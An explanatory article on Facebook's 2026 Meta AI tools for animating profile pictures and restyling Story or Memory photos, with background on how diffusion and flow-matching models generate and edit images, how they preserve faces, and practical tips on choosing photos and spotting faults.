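# Facebook's AI Tools for Animating Profile Pictures and Restyling Posts

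## What Meta announced in February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Facebook's owner, Meta, announced three Meta AI features for Facebook in a post titled *Animate Your Facebook Profile Picture With Meta AI*. Meta uses the name Meta AI for both its AI assistant and the AI tools in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The first feature turns a still profile picture into a moving clip, which the user can share to Feed and view on their profile. The second, Restyle, changes the look of a photo in Stories or Memories through either a menu or a written instruction. The third puts a moving background, such as falling leaves or ocean waves, behind a text post in Feed.

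Feed is the main stream of posts that Facebook users scroll through. Posts there stay up until the person who posted them deletes them, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site about online advertising. Stories are photo or video posts that disappear after 24 hours. Digital Trends' *How to use Facebook Stories* describes them as a series of circles at the top of Feed that open with a tap. People and Pages (the public profiles of businesses, organisations and celebrities) both post Stories, according to Meta's *Facebook Stories AI system*.

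Memories shows users their own older posts and lets them share these again. By default, only the user sees it. Meta's *All of Your Facebook Memories Are Now in One Place* (2018) lists three ways to reach it: a bookmark in the menu, notifications, and messages in the user's own Feed. AARP, the American organisation for older people, notes that memories do not appear on the public news feed. A restyled Memory therefore reaches other people only when its owner shares it, which under the February design means posting it as a Story. Meta also said that it would recommend Memories with Restyle options inside Stories, so some users will come across the tool without looking for it.

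The tools differ in how much they let the user decide. Profile pictures can be animated only with presets, which are ready-made effects the user picks from a menu. Meta named five (natural, party hat, confetti, wave and heart) and promised more during the year. MacRumors' *Facebook Adding AI Profile Picture Animations and Story Editing Tools* found no sign of an option for custom animations. Restyle accepts either a preset or a prompt, a written instruction telling the AI what to make or change. For text posts, users again choose from a menu, this time of animated backgrounds. Still backgrounds were already common on text posts, according to PetaPixel's *Facebook Profile Pictures Can Now Be Animated with AI*.

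The restriction on profile pictures is Meta's choice, since its own app Vibes lets people upload a photo and type how it should move. Meta advises them on its help page to be detailed. The Facebook presets may also be prompts themselves. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), published in July about a newer image model, described presets as "suggested prompts". If the February presets work the same way, tapping "anime" sends the model a sentence that someone at Meta wrote in advance. Meta has not confirmed this for the Facebook tools.

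### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Meta has not said what kind of model it uses for the animations and Restyle. It is most likely a diffusion model, which makes an image or video by removing noise step by step. Turner, Diaconu and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps*, call this family "very popular" and list image and video generation first among its successes. That is a reason to expect that Meta uses diffusion, but it does not confirm it. The rest of this account describes the general method as published.

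*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) presented the method in the form that most introductions still follow. The method gradually adds noise, or random speckle like the picture on an untuned television, to a photo until nothing of the photo remains. It trains a neural network (a program with a very large number of adjustable values) to reverse this process, then runs the network on speckle that never contained a photo to produce a new image.

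A convenient property of the noise is that nobody has to add it one step at a time. A single formula gives the picture at any step $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and the two square roots set how much of each goes into the mix. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. With their settings, the clean picture has a weight of about 0.95 at step 100, 0.28 at step 500 and 0.006 at step 1,000, where the mix is almost entirely noise.

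Training repeats one small exercise many times. The computer draws a picture from the training set, a step number and some fresh noise, and mixes them by the formula. The network receives the mixture and the step number, and has to work out what noise went in. The computer then adjusts the network's values slightly so that its next estimate comes out closer. The quantity that training tries to make small is

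$$L_{\text{simple}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon,\; t\right)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

and its symbols have these meanings:

- $x_0$ is a training picture, written as a long list of numbers for the colours of its pixels, on a scale from −1 to 1.
- $t$ is the step number, any whole number from 1 to $T$ with equal chance, where $T$ is the total number of steps (1,000 in the paper).
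- $\epsilon$ is the noise: one random number for each number in the picture, from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
- $\bar{\alpha}_t$ sets how much of the picture survives at step $t$. It is the product of $(1-\beta_s)$ over all steps $s$ from 1 to $t$, where $\beta_s$ is the variance of the noise that step $s$ adds. In the paper $\beta_s$ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02.
- $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable values in the network, and $\epsilon_\theta(\cdot, t)$ for the network's estimate of the noise, given the noisy picture and the step number.
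- $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between the true noise and the estimate.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random choices of step, picture and noise.

Simple algebra recovers the picture from the mixture and the noise, so the network could in principle be trained to predict either the picture or the noise. Ho and colleagues found early on that predicting the picture directly gave worse images. They also found that this plain average worked better than the more principled formula from which they derived it. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of tiny colour images, the plain version scored 3.17 and the fuller one 13.51 on a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better. Their explanation is that the plain version puts less weight on nearly clean pictures, where the task is easy, so training focuses on the harder ones.

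To make a new picture, the computer starts from an image of pure noise. At each step, from 1,000 down to 1, the network estimates the noise in the image, and the computer subtracts a fraction of that estimate and adds back a little fresh noise. It adds no fresh noise at the final step.

Without further input, such a model generates a plausible picture of the kind it was trained on, but nobody can choose which one. To control the result, developers add an input $c$ (the condition), which contains whatever the picture should match. They write the network as $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$ and otherwise leave the training objective unchanged. For text, another network first converts the words into numbers. Because the training pictures have captions, the model learns which noise estimates go with which words, so the prompt influences the picture at every step, for example toward a beach or a cityscape.

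Developers commonly use a photo to steer the process in two ways. They can supply it as the condition, so that the network receives the original at each step and can preserve the parts that should stay. They can also start from the photo plus some noise, instead of pure noise. As the weights above show, starting from step 100 keeps most of the photo, so the model can do little more than retouch it, while starting from step 500 keeps only the broad layout and lets the prompt change far more. This trade-off exists whether or not an app gives users a slider to control it.

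Image-to-video generation, which produces a video's frames from one starting image, extends the same idea. The network starts with a whole stack of noisy frames and, conditioned on the still photo, removes the noise from all of them together so that each frame fits its neighbours. A preset such as "wave" would then add an instruction about the motion. The model has to invent anything the photo does not show, such as the waving hand.

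### What Meta left out

Meta did not name the model behind any of the three features. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*, dated 7 July 2026, presents those two as the first media models from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, so the February tools must have launched on something else. Even a later switch to Muse Image would not show whether the tools use diffusion, because Meta describes that model as using "visual tokens" for generation and never calls it a diffusion model.

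Meta also did not give the length or resolution of the clips. Its phrase "in seconds" refers to how long users wait for an animation. In *Meta Brings Animated Profile Pictures, AI Restyle Stories, and Text Backdrops*, Makwana (2026) calls the results "short looping animations", which may well be right, though Meta did not mention a loop. It is also unclear where the clips play. Meta mentioned only the profile itself and a shared post in Feed, but profile pictures also appear beside comments and in search results, and PPC Land expected the animated ones to attract attention throughout Facebook.

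Meta said it was rolling the features out "on Facebook" without naming any countries, and used the word "gradually" only for the text-post backgrounds. PPC Land reported that the features were available "globally", on the mobile app and the website, but gave no source. Meta does sometimes name places, as it did for Muse Image (Instagram Stories in the US and WhatsApp in limited countries), so the omission in February is weak evidence for a worldwide launch. Meta also gave no age limits or usage targets. It hoped for "meaningful interactions and conversations with friends" but gave no figure that outsiders could use to judge the result.

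Some press accounts fill these gaps with details of uncertain origin. PPC Land wrote that the system "analyzes facial features, positioning, and composition" and applies motion graphics to the still image. It cited no source for this and acknowledged in the same paragraph that Meta had specified no technical requirements. Some of the description is plausible. Meta recommends a photo of one person with a clearly visible face, which would suit a tool that first locates the face, but would also suit a general video model that handles crowds poorly. Motion graphics could explain confetti falling in front of a portrait, but are unlikely to explain a person starting to wave. PPC Land's guess that the processing happens on Meta's servers rather than on the phone is reasonable but unconfirmed.

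Global Dating Insights, a trade publication, similarly calls the text-post backgrounds AI-generated. Meta's opening line describes the new features as a group as "powered by Meta AI", but its instructions for text posts only involve choosing a background from a menu, and artists or a camera could have produced every background on it. MacRumors also lists a "headphones" animation and PetaPixel a "low-poly" style, neither of which appears in the text of Meta's announcement. Both may come from the pictures that accompanied it.

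### Changes since February

Several later products share the name Muse, and only some of them bear on Facebook's photo tools. The main dates up to early December 2026 are these:

- **15 June:** Meta's *New AI Tools to Help You Make Things Happen on Facebook* (2026) introduced presets that change clothing, hair and accessories in Stories and profile pictures; the date comes from Bonk (2026), in *Facebook's new AI tools offer more of the same*.
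- **7 July:** Meta launched Muse Image in Meta AI and described it as "coming soon" to Facebook, while Muse Video, its companion for moving pictures, appeared only as a preview.
- **10 July:** Meta withdrew an option, three days old, that let people generate images by naming someone's public Instagram account.
- **8 September:** Meta released an assistant called simply Muse, which carries out tasks in a web browser of its own and is a separate product from the photo tools, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports.
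- **5 November:** Tom's Guide's *Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now* covered dancing videos of a user's avatar, for Instagram Stories and not for Facebook.

Meta appears to have made no announcement by early December that Muse Image had reached Facebook.

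## Animating a profile picture

The animation tool sits behind the profile picture itself. Meta described what the tool does but gave no menu path, so the name of the option comes from two outside guides. Kata (2026) wrote one of them, *Meta AI's New Take on Your Facebook Profile Picture*, for the social-media software company Metricool. The other appeared on the technology site Gizbot. Put together, they give this order:

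1. Tap the profile picture.
2. Choose "Animated profile picture".
3. Pick a photo from the camera roll (the photos and videos stored on the phone) or one already on Facebook.
4. Choose a preset: natural, party hat, confetti, wave or heart.
5. Wait a few seconds for the clip, then watch it through at least twice.
6. Save it, and share it to Feed if friends should see it there too.

Watching the clip twice is an optional precaution, because some faults show only when it starts again. Gizbot lists saving as a separate step, while Kata writes that the animation will be live on Facebook within seconds of choosing a preset. If no save button appears, the animation may already be live, so it's worth checking the profile straight away.

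Kata mentions no undo button, but users can replace a bad result. On a phone, they can tap the profile picture again and choose another photo from the gallery or Instagram. On a computer, they can upload one. Kata also lists a "greeting" animation, which is most likely what Meta calls "wave", so labels may vary between versions of the app.

Meta promised more animations for seasonal moments and special events. As of early December 2026, it appears to have announced none by name, though it could add a preset to the menu without an announcement. The clothing and hair presets from June also work on profile pictures, but they change a person's appearance rather than animate the picture.

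### How one photo becomes a clip

Meta has not named the model behind the animations, but it has published detailed accounts of two earlier systems that generate video. These are the best public guide to what probably happens after someone taps a preset. *Animated Stickers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a diffusion model for animating the small cartoon pictures people send in chats, which Meta was then testing with the public. *Movie Gen* (Movie Gen team, Meta, 2024) describes a far larger system for realistic video, whose main network has 30 billion parameters. Neither team was working on Facebook profile pictures, and Meta may well have changed its methods since.

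First, a network called an encoder compresses the picture's pixels into a much smaller grid of numbers. A matching decoder turns such a grid back into pixels. Movie Gen uses an encoder and decoder trained to shrink a video eightfold in height, width and time, and treats a photo as a video with a single frame. For a clip of 48 frames, each 768 by 768 pixels, this reduces about 85 million colour values to about 885,000 numbers. Generating the clip in compressed form takes far less computing, but the decoder then has to reconstruct fine detail such as eyelashes.

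The encoded photo then goes to the network that generates the frames. Yan and colleagues made one copy of it for each frame and attached that copy to the frame's noise, so the network receives the whole photo for every frame it generates. The instruction, for example "a person waving", enters the network separately.

Photo and instruction can pull in different directions, so the sticker model has a way to set the strength of each. At every step the computer runs the network with neither input, with the photo alone, and with both, and combines the three noise estimates:

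$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(\varnothing,\varnothing) + \sigma_I\big[\epsilon(c_I,\varnothing)-\epsilon(\varnothing,\varnothing)\big] + \sigma_T\big[\epsilon(c_I,c_T)-\epsilon(c_I,\varnothing)\big]$$

- $\epsilon(\cdot,\cdot)$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the clip, given a photo and a text. (The noisy clip itself is also an input, omitted here to keep the line short.)
- $c_I$ is the encoded photo, $c_T$ the encoded text, and $\varnothing$ an empty input.
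- $\sigma_I$ and $\sigma_T$ are multipliers for the photo and the text.
- $\tilde{\epsilon}$ is the combined estimate that the computer uses to remove noise.

The first bracket is the photo's effect on the estimate, and the second is the text's additional effect. Yan and colleagues set the photo's multiplier between 7.5 and 9 and the text's between 1.5 and 3. If Facebook's presets are ready-written prompts, "wave" would enter through $c_T$, and Meta's engineers would have to strike a similar balance. The person hardly moves when the text has too little weight, but moves freely and may stop looking like themselves when the photo has too little.

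Both systems remove the noise from all the frames together, working on the compressed clip. The Movie Gen team used a close relative of diffusion called flow matching, which blends the clip and the noise along an almost straight line:

$$X_t = t\,X_1 + \big(1-(1-\sigma_{\min})\,t\big)X_0, \qquad V_t = X_1-(1-\sigma_{\min})X_0$$

Here $X_1$ is the compressed training clip, $X_0$ is pure noise, $t$ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (almost all clip), and $\sigma_{\min}$ is a constant, 0.00001. The network receives the blend $X_t$ and learns to predict $V_t$, the direction from the noise to the clip. To make a new video, the model starts from noise and takes small steps in the predicted direction. The team found that this worked better than the usual diffusion training. Meta's February tool could therefore belong to this related family of models. A user would notice no difference, since both kinds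 of model gradually turn noise into a clip, using the photo as a guide.

Frames generated together must still be consistent with each other, and a part of the network called attention keeps them consistent. For each small patch of the clip, attention computes how relevant every other patch is and mixes in information from the relevant ones. Yan and colleagues started with a model for still pictures and added attention layers that connect frames across time. In *Movie Gen*, every patch can use information from every other patch, including those in earlier and later frames, so the colour of a collar in the last frame can depend directly on the collar in the first.

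Comparing every pair of patches takes a lot of computation. A three-second clip at that model's settings has 13,824 patches and about 191 million pairs. A 16-second clip, the longest the team's model makes, has about 5 times as many patches and 28 times as many pairs. The computation alone would be a good reason for a free profile-picture tool to keep its clips short.

Finally, the decoder turns the cleaned grid back into video. Each compressed frame expands into eight ordinary frames, or half a second at 16 frames a second. The Movie Gen team then used a separate network to enlarge the video from 768 pixels to full high definition, 1,080 pixels.

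Generating an animation can be quick. Yan and colleagues trained their sticker model to finish in 8 noise-removal steps, compared with Ho and colleagues' 1,000. It made eight small frames in 0.73 seconds on a single H100, a data-centre processor. Meta's own methods, already two years old, were easily fast enough to deliver the animation "in seconds" that it promised, even with more frames and a sharper picture.

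Meta previewed a later model, Muse Video, in July 2026 but has not published its design. The model generates sound along with the picture, and on 5 July it ranked third for text-to-video on Arena, a site where people vote between the outputs of rival models. That ranking is for videos made from written descriptions, so it is little help in judging how well the model would preserve a real person's face. Meta listed physically accurate fast motion among the remaining gaps. One of its demonstration prompts, for a video of a duck with five ducklings, includes the instruction "the same five throughout the entire video" and rules out adding, removing or duplicating any, which suggests the writer did not trust the model to keep the number constant without being told. Meta has promised Muse Video to creators and to Meta AI, but has not mentioned profile pictures.

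### Why Meta asks for one face and empty hands

Meta recommends a photo of one person facing the camera, with a clearly visible face and no objects in their hands. It gives no reasons, but the published methods suggest several.

Facebook has not published the length or frame rate of these clips, but suppose one lasts 3 seconds at 16 frames a second, the rate the Movie Gen team used for its longest videos. The photo supplies at most one of the clip's 48 frames, and may not supply even that one exactly, because that frame still passes through the encoder and decoder. The model generates the other 47, guided by the photo and by patterns in the training videos.

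Yan and colleagues also found that frames further in time from the given picture were more likely to contain inconsistencies or visible errors. The motion became more consistent when they treated the picture as the fourth of eight frames in each training clip, instead of the first. In the 48-frame example, moving the photo from first place to the middle reduces the greatest distance between it and any other frame from 47 frames to 24. Yan and colleagues also made the change because a sticker made from a phrase like "two people high-fiving" usually shows the middle or end of the action. This reason applies less well to profile pictures, since most people in them have not begun to wave.

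To animate a wave in a head-and-shoulders portrait, the model has to invent a hand, a wrist and probably a sleeve, and keep them all the same from frame to frame. The Movie Gen team trained its model on roughly 100 million video clips and used a list of 600 human verbs and expressions to find footage of people, who appear in at least 60% of the high-resolution clips. Because the model learned from other people's hands, it may give someone with a tattooed wrist, a wedding ring or a missing finger a convincing hand that doesn't look like their own.

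Three example photos, with made-up sizes, show how much the choice matters. The arithmetic follows the compression in *Movie Gen*.

The first example is a portrait 768 pixels square in which one face, about 384 pixels wide, looks straight at the camera. After compression, the face covers 24 by 24 patches, or 576, so the eyes, nose and mouth each span many patches. With the natural preset, the model probably has to generate little that isn't in the photo beyond closed eyelids for a blink and perhaps teeth if a closed smile opens. This photo should work well with most presets, though a wave would be the hardest to animate.

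Consider a group photo of the same size, in which six people's faces are each about 96 pixels wide. Each face covers 36 patches (6 by 6), a sixteenth as many as in the portrait. A small error that would go unnoticed in a large face can change the expression of a small one, and the model has six faces to get right. A wave preset also doesn't specify who should wave, and where arms overlap, the model may attach a moving arm to the wrong person. Cropping to one face makes it clear who should move but adds no detail, so a photo taken closer up is a better remedy.

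The third photo is as good as the first, except that the person holds a cup near their chin. The face is large, but the cup hides part of it and most of the fingers holding it. If the head turns or the hand drops, the model must fill in the hidden part of the jaw. The wave preset is riskier still because the visible hand is holding the cup. The person might wave the cup, the cup might dissolve, or an extra hand might rise from the edge of the picture. Confetti or a heart would probably be safer, provided those presets don't move the arms.

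Kata recommends 320 by 320 pixels for profile pictures in general, to avoid blurring. A face that fills half the width of such a picture would cover only 100 patches under the same compression. Meta has set no minimum size for animation, and there is little reason to shrink a sharp original before choosing it.

### Faults to look for

The fault people will probably mind most is identity drift, in which the generated face comes to look less like the person in the photo. It can be hard to catch because it is often gradual. The eyes move slightly apart, the jaw narrows, or the skin looks ten years younger, but each frame looks reasonable beside the one before. Comparing a frame near the end of the clip with the photo makes the drift easier to see. Friends and relatives may notice it sooner than the owner, who mostly knows the face from mirrors.

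Errors are more visible in hands. Fingers fuse, bend the wrong way or change in number from one moment to the next, usually while the hand is moving fastest. At normal speed this may pass as blur, so it is easier to spot by pausing in the middle of the wave. The compression could contribute, because it stores eight frames as one, and a hand may swing across and back within a single compressed frame.

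An animation can distort a person's glasses even when it preserves the face perfectly. Glasses have thin, straight edges that make errors easy to see. As the head turns, a rim may bend, one lens may grow larger than the other, or an arm may separate from the ear. Earrings and necklaces can have similar errors.

Backgrounds may move when they should not. The model generates the background as well as the person anew in each frame, so a door frame can sway or a bookshelf can ripple around the outline of the head. A bystander may also start to move. The training data may encourage this, since the Movie Gen team removed videos with no motion, and a model trained on few motionless scenes may tend to add movement.

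The remaining fault appears only when the clip restarts. If the last frame does not match the first, the head or hand snaps back. Makwana described the Facebook animations as looping, and if that is right, a three-second clip with this fault would jump 20 times a minute. Yan and colleagues found such jumps unpleasant in their stickers and left them for future work. Raters had passed 99.9% of those stickers on looping, but they were asked only whether the animation played in a continuous loop, which it can do even if it jumps at each restart.

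The rest of that evaluation gives some idea of how common the other faults were in one of Meta's own systems. Three people rated each sticker, and the pass rates count only the stickers on which all three agreed. About 67% were free of flicker and distortion, and in 79% the characters and objects stayed in proportion and consistent. Every other question about motion had a pass rate of at least 92%. Yan and colleagues suspected that stickers with more motion had more chances to go wrong. The percentages describe cartoons from early 2024 and can't be applied to photographs in 2026, partly because stickers have plain backgrounds, without details such as bookshelves that could ripple. But the suspected link with motion makes sense for photos too, and is a reason to try natural before wave.

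When a clip fails, changing the preset is the quickest fix to try, but changing the photo is likely to help more. Rerunning the same preset on the same photo could also work, since these models start from fresh random noise, though Meta has not said whether Facebook's tool would produce a different clip.

### How well models keep a face

Researchers measure identity drift with face-recognition software. Such software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, and its developers train it so that two pictures of one person give similar lists. *Stand-In* (2025), on a method for controlling who appears in a generated video, uses a common form of the score. It compares the face in the original picture with each face that the software detects in the video, and takes the average:

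$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(p)}{\lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(p)\rVert}$$

- $p$ is the face in the original photo, and $x_i$ is the $i$-th face detected in the clip.
- $N$ is the number of detected faces.
- $\phi(\cdot)$ is the list of numbers that the face-recognition network produces.
- The fraction is the cosine similarity of two lists. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing to do with each other.

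A score of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of the likeness survives, because a smile or a turn of the head also lowers the score, and different recognition networks give different numbers. *Stand-In* uses the CurricularFace network. *Identity-Preserving Text-to-Video Generation via Agentic Enhancement and Semantic Repair* (2026), an entry in a competition with 200 test cases, reports scores from both CurricularFace and a second network, ArcFace. Both works start from a reference face and a written description of the scene. Facebook's task is narrower because it has to animate the photo itself.

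Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested that narrower task in *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*. The researchers, mostly from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, had three video models each animate 600 scenes with small faces, then applied their own training method and repeated the test.

| Model | Face similarity before | Face similarity after | Change |
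|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's in-house model | 0.477 | 0.696 | +45.9% |
| Wan 2.2, smaller version | 0.379 | 0.546 | +44.1% |
| Wan 2.2, larger version | 0.578 | 0.694 | +20.1% |

The "before" column is more useful here because it shows how capable models performed without special treatment. A video can move smoothly even as the person's face changes into someone else's. The larger version of Wan 2.2, a model that Alibaba released openly, scored 0.980 for smoothness on a standard test but only 0.578 for face similarity.

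Shen and colleagues blame a mismatch between training and use. The network is ordinarily trained on noisy versions of real videos, but in use it has to continue from its own half-finished output, which contains small mistakes it was not trained to correct. These mistakes add up, and the face drifts towards what the group calls the "average face". The face may also change abruptly when something covers it or the head turns far to the side. This is a good argument for choosing a photo with a clearly visible face, as Meta advises, and without the cup.

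Their remedy trains the network on its own output. The computer generates a clip from pure noise, ArcFace scores how closely the faces in it match those in a real video of the same person, and the computer adjusts the network to raise the score. The adjustment covers only the last four noise-removal steps, where fine details such as facial features take shape. Because the training directly rewards face similarity, a rise in face similarity is partly to be expected, so the group also showed 96 volunteers pairs of clips made from 50 of the test images. They preferred the new versions for preserving identity and rated the two versions about equally on visual quality, movement and match to the instruction.

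A high face-similarity score can even be a bad sign, because the surest way to keep a face similar to a photo is to stop it from moving. Some versions of the method did more or less that. Shen and colleagues used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to identify clips with unnaturally rigid faces. For the larger Wan model, the share of such clips rose from 7% before any extra training to 10% with the full method. Without a penalty for straying too far from the original model, face similarity was 0.754, compared with 0.694 for the full method, but 58% of the clips had rigid faces. Both figures were the highest of any version. Without the comparison with many real frames, similarity was 0.739 and 52% of the clips had rigid faces.

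An average can also hide a run of frames in which the face no longer matches. Suppose one 48-frame clip scores 0.70 in every frame, and another scores 0.80 for 36 frames and 0.40 for the last 12. Both average 0.70, but the face in the second looks like someone else's for the last three-quarters of a second. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026), which deals with still pictures, addresses this problem by adding a match rate, the share of results that reach a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the match rate across frames would be 100% for the first clip and 75% for the second. If a face breaks up so badly that the software no longer detects it, a score like the one in *Stand-In* may leave that frame out.

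Meta has published no such figures for its profile-picture tool. Shen and colleagues chose small faces because they are difficult, so a close portrait should fare better than their 600 scenes. Video models have also improved since October 2025. The scores cover only the face, so even a top score would not show whether the glasses are accurate. The group lists jewellery, accessories and clothing as future work.

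### Presets and the free-text Animate tool

Meta offers a less restricted way to animate a photo in its separate Meta AI app. According to Meta's help page, the user taps Upload, selects an image, types an instruction that starts with "Animate" and taps Send. On the Meta AI website, images already in the user's collection have an Animate button for a standard animation and a Custom animate button for a detailed prompt. The standard option is more like Facebook's presets because neither requires a written prompt.

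Free text lets users fit the movement to the photo. Someone whose hands are out of the picture could write "Animate this portrait with a blink and a slight smile, and keep the background still". The model would have to invent far less than it would for a wave, though it may not follow every part of the instruction. For a more ambitious request, such as turning around to wave, it would have to invent the back of the person's head. Users can also reword the instruction after a poor result, whereas on Facebook they can only switch to another preset or photo.

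An advantage of a fixed menu is that Meta can test five presets on many faces before anyone uses them, which it cannot do for every sentence people might type. This can involve a lot of selection. For the sticker project, Yan and colleagues started with 15,000 prompts, generated animations from them with several models, and had two groups of reviewers discard any that moved badly or were distorted. They used the roughly 1,500 prompts that remained to train the final model. If Meta prepared its profile-picture presets in a similar way, "wave" on Facebook could well work better than a hastily typed "make me wave" in the app, even if both use the same model.

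The tools also differ in speed and in where users can post the clip. Meta warns that the Animate tool may take some time to make a video, and that the apps are not yet available everywhere. Users can post the video to the Meta AI and Vibes feeds. The help page doesn't describe a way to set it as a Facebook profile picture, so the presets remain the direct way to animate one.

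## Restyling a photo for Stories or Memories

Restyle edits a photo without animating it. The first three steps below come from Meta's February announcement, and the fourth, a comparison, is an optional precaution.

1. Upload a photo to Stories, or open Memories and pick one to share to Stories.
2. Tap Restyle.
3. Write a prompt, or choose a preset from Styles, Moods, Lighting, Colors or Backdrops.
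4. Compare the result with the original photo, then share it.

People who respond to one of Facebook's recommended Memories start at step 2, perhaps with a photo they had forgotten about.

Meta's example presets are anime and illustrated (Styles), glowy (Moods), ethereal (Lighting), cool and pink (Colors), and beach and cityscape (Backdrops). They vary widely in how much of the photo they redraw. A cooler colour scheme needs no new objects, a beach backdrop replaces everything behind the person, and anime redraws the whole picture.

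### How Restyle reached Facebook

Restyle appeared on Instagram first. PetaPixel's *Meta Adds AI Tools to Instagram Stories That Lets You Edit Photos* (2025) covered it in late October, with screenshots of presets called Sketch, 8-bit, Manga and Anime. Instagram's guide describes three options, Add, Remove and Change, each of which the user completes with a description. Users can also type a free prompt or apply a preset, which they can follow with typed changes. Restyle works on short videos too, but only with presets.

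In February, Meta described Facebook's version only for still images and did not mention the three options. Starting a Facebook prompt with one of the same verbs, as in "Remove the bin behind me", is still a simple way to make the request clear.

Meta added clothing, hair and accessory presets in June 2026. In Stories, the user taps the AI Edit icon and selects Wear It. For a profile picture, the user taps the picture, then "Restyle profile picture with AI", then Wardrobe. Meta suggested putting on a team jersey this way. The choice matters because a Story disappears after 24 hours, while a profile picture stays until its owner replaces it. Meta called the Stories button "Restyle" in its February text and "AI Edit" in its June text, but did not explain whether it had renamed the button or added a second one.

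In July Meta launched Muse Image, its newer image model, and used it for more than 30 new effects in Instagram Stories. 91mobiles' *Meta introduces Muse Image for AI image generation* reports that users reach them through Restyle. According to Instagram's *New Effects in Stories from Meta AI* (2026), the effects are available only in the US. Some, such as Night Flash, adjust the lighting, and others, such as Puffer, change the clothes. Instagram also added a row of thumbnails that preview each effect on the user's own photo.

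Facebook was supposed to get Muse Image next, and Quartz (2026) reported that it would arrive later in the year. As of early December, Meta doesn't appear to have announced its arrival on Facebook or any resulting change to Facebook's Restyle. Meta could have switched models without an announcement, and users couldn't easily tell. Anyone who wants to use Muse Image for a Facebook Story can make the picture in the Meta AI app, download it and upload it as an ordinary photo.

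Restyle has kept spreading. In October, gen-ai.news' *No, I Don’t Want to Restyle My Photo With AI* (2026) described a WhatsApp pop-up that offers "Restyle with AI" when people share a photo. Its main complaint was the timing, since most people sharing a photo just want to send it. The timing is less of a problem with Facebook's recommended Memories because they appear while someone is browsing Stories.

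### How a model follows an editing instruction

Meta has not disclosed how Restyle works, but *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) shows how software can follow an instruction such as "add a beach" while keeping most of a photo. The method uses a diffusion model trained to take a photo and a written instruction and produce the edited photo in seconds.

Earlier methods usually needed a description of the whole finished picture. One of them, SDEdit, starts from the photo with some noise added. Brooks and colleagues found that it worked reasonably well for style changes but had trouble preserving identity, especially when the edit was large.

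To learn from instructions, a model needs many examples of a picture, an instruction and the correct result. Few such examples existed, so the researchers made their own. They wrote edits for 700 captions by hand and used them to train the language model GPT-3, which then wrote 454,445 more. For the caption "photograph of a girl riding a horse", it could produce the instruction "have her ride a dragon" and a matching new caption. The image model Stable Diffusion then turned each pair of captions into a pair of pictures.

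Two nearly identical captions can produce completely different pictures, so the researchers used a technique called Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses some of the internal calculations from the first picture when generating the second. For each pair of captions, they generated 100 pairs of pictures with varying degrees of similarity, then used software to select the pairs in which the pictures had changed in the same way as the captions. A model trained without this selection kept less of the source photo, probably because if the girl's face also changes in the dragon picture, the model learns that a new face is part of the edit.

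The finished model combines three noise estimates in the same way as Meta's model for animated stickers. With $s_I$ as the weight of the photo and $s_T$ as the weight of the text, the formula is, in short:

$$\text{combined}=\text{neither input}+s_I\,(\text{photo only}-\text{neither input})+s_T\,(\text{photo and text}-\text{photo only})$$

Brooks and colleagues usually got the best edits with a text weight of 5 to 10 and a photo weight of 1 to 1.5. The sticker model used nearly the opposite balance, with more weight on the photo. An animation should mostly preserve the picture, while an editor has to change it.

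An example with made-up numbers shows why edits spread. Suppose the instruction is "replace the background with a beach", the photo weight is 1.5, and the text weight is either 7.5 or 5. The table follows two of the many numbers in the compressed picture, one from the background and one from the face.

| | Neither input | Photo only | Photo and text | Combined, $s_T=7.5$ | Combined, $s_T=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
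| Background | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 1.05 |
| Face | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

For the background, the first combined value is 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.30 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 1.30. The text changed the estimate by only 0.10, but the formula increases that change to 0.75, which is enough for a beach to replace a street.

The text should have had no effect on the face, but it had a tiny one of 0.02, which the same multiplier enlarged to 0.15. Without this effect, the combined value for the face would have been 0.55 instead of 0.70. Lowering the text weight to 5 reduces the effect on the face to 0.10, but also weakens the beach from 0.75 to 0.50. *Focus on Your Instruction* (2023), which builds on this model, describes the same trade-off.

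Brooks and colleagues adjusted the weights separately for each picture. Meta has not described such a control in Restyle. If Restyle's model works similarly, Meta must choose settings that suit most photos, perhaps different ones for each preset.

### How newer editing models differ

The 2022 model receives the instruction through a part of the network that Stable Diffusion originally used for captions. Many newer editors add a language model that can also process images, so they can use the photo to identify "the woman on the left." *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes three recent editors whose weights anyone can download. Step1X-Edit passes the photo and instruction through such a language model and condenses its output for the diffusion model. Qwen-Image-Edit processes the photo's meaning and visual detail separately. FLUX.2-dev uses rectified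 flow, a method related to diffusion, and has 32 billion adjustable values. All three still have a setting for how strongly to follow the prompt, so the trade-off remains.

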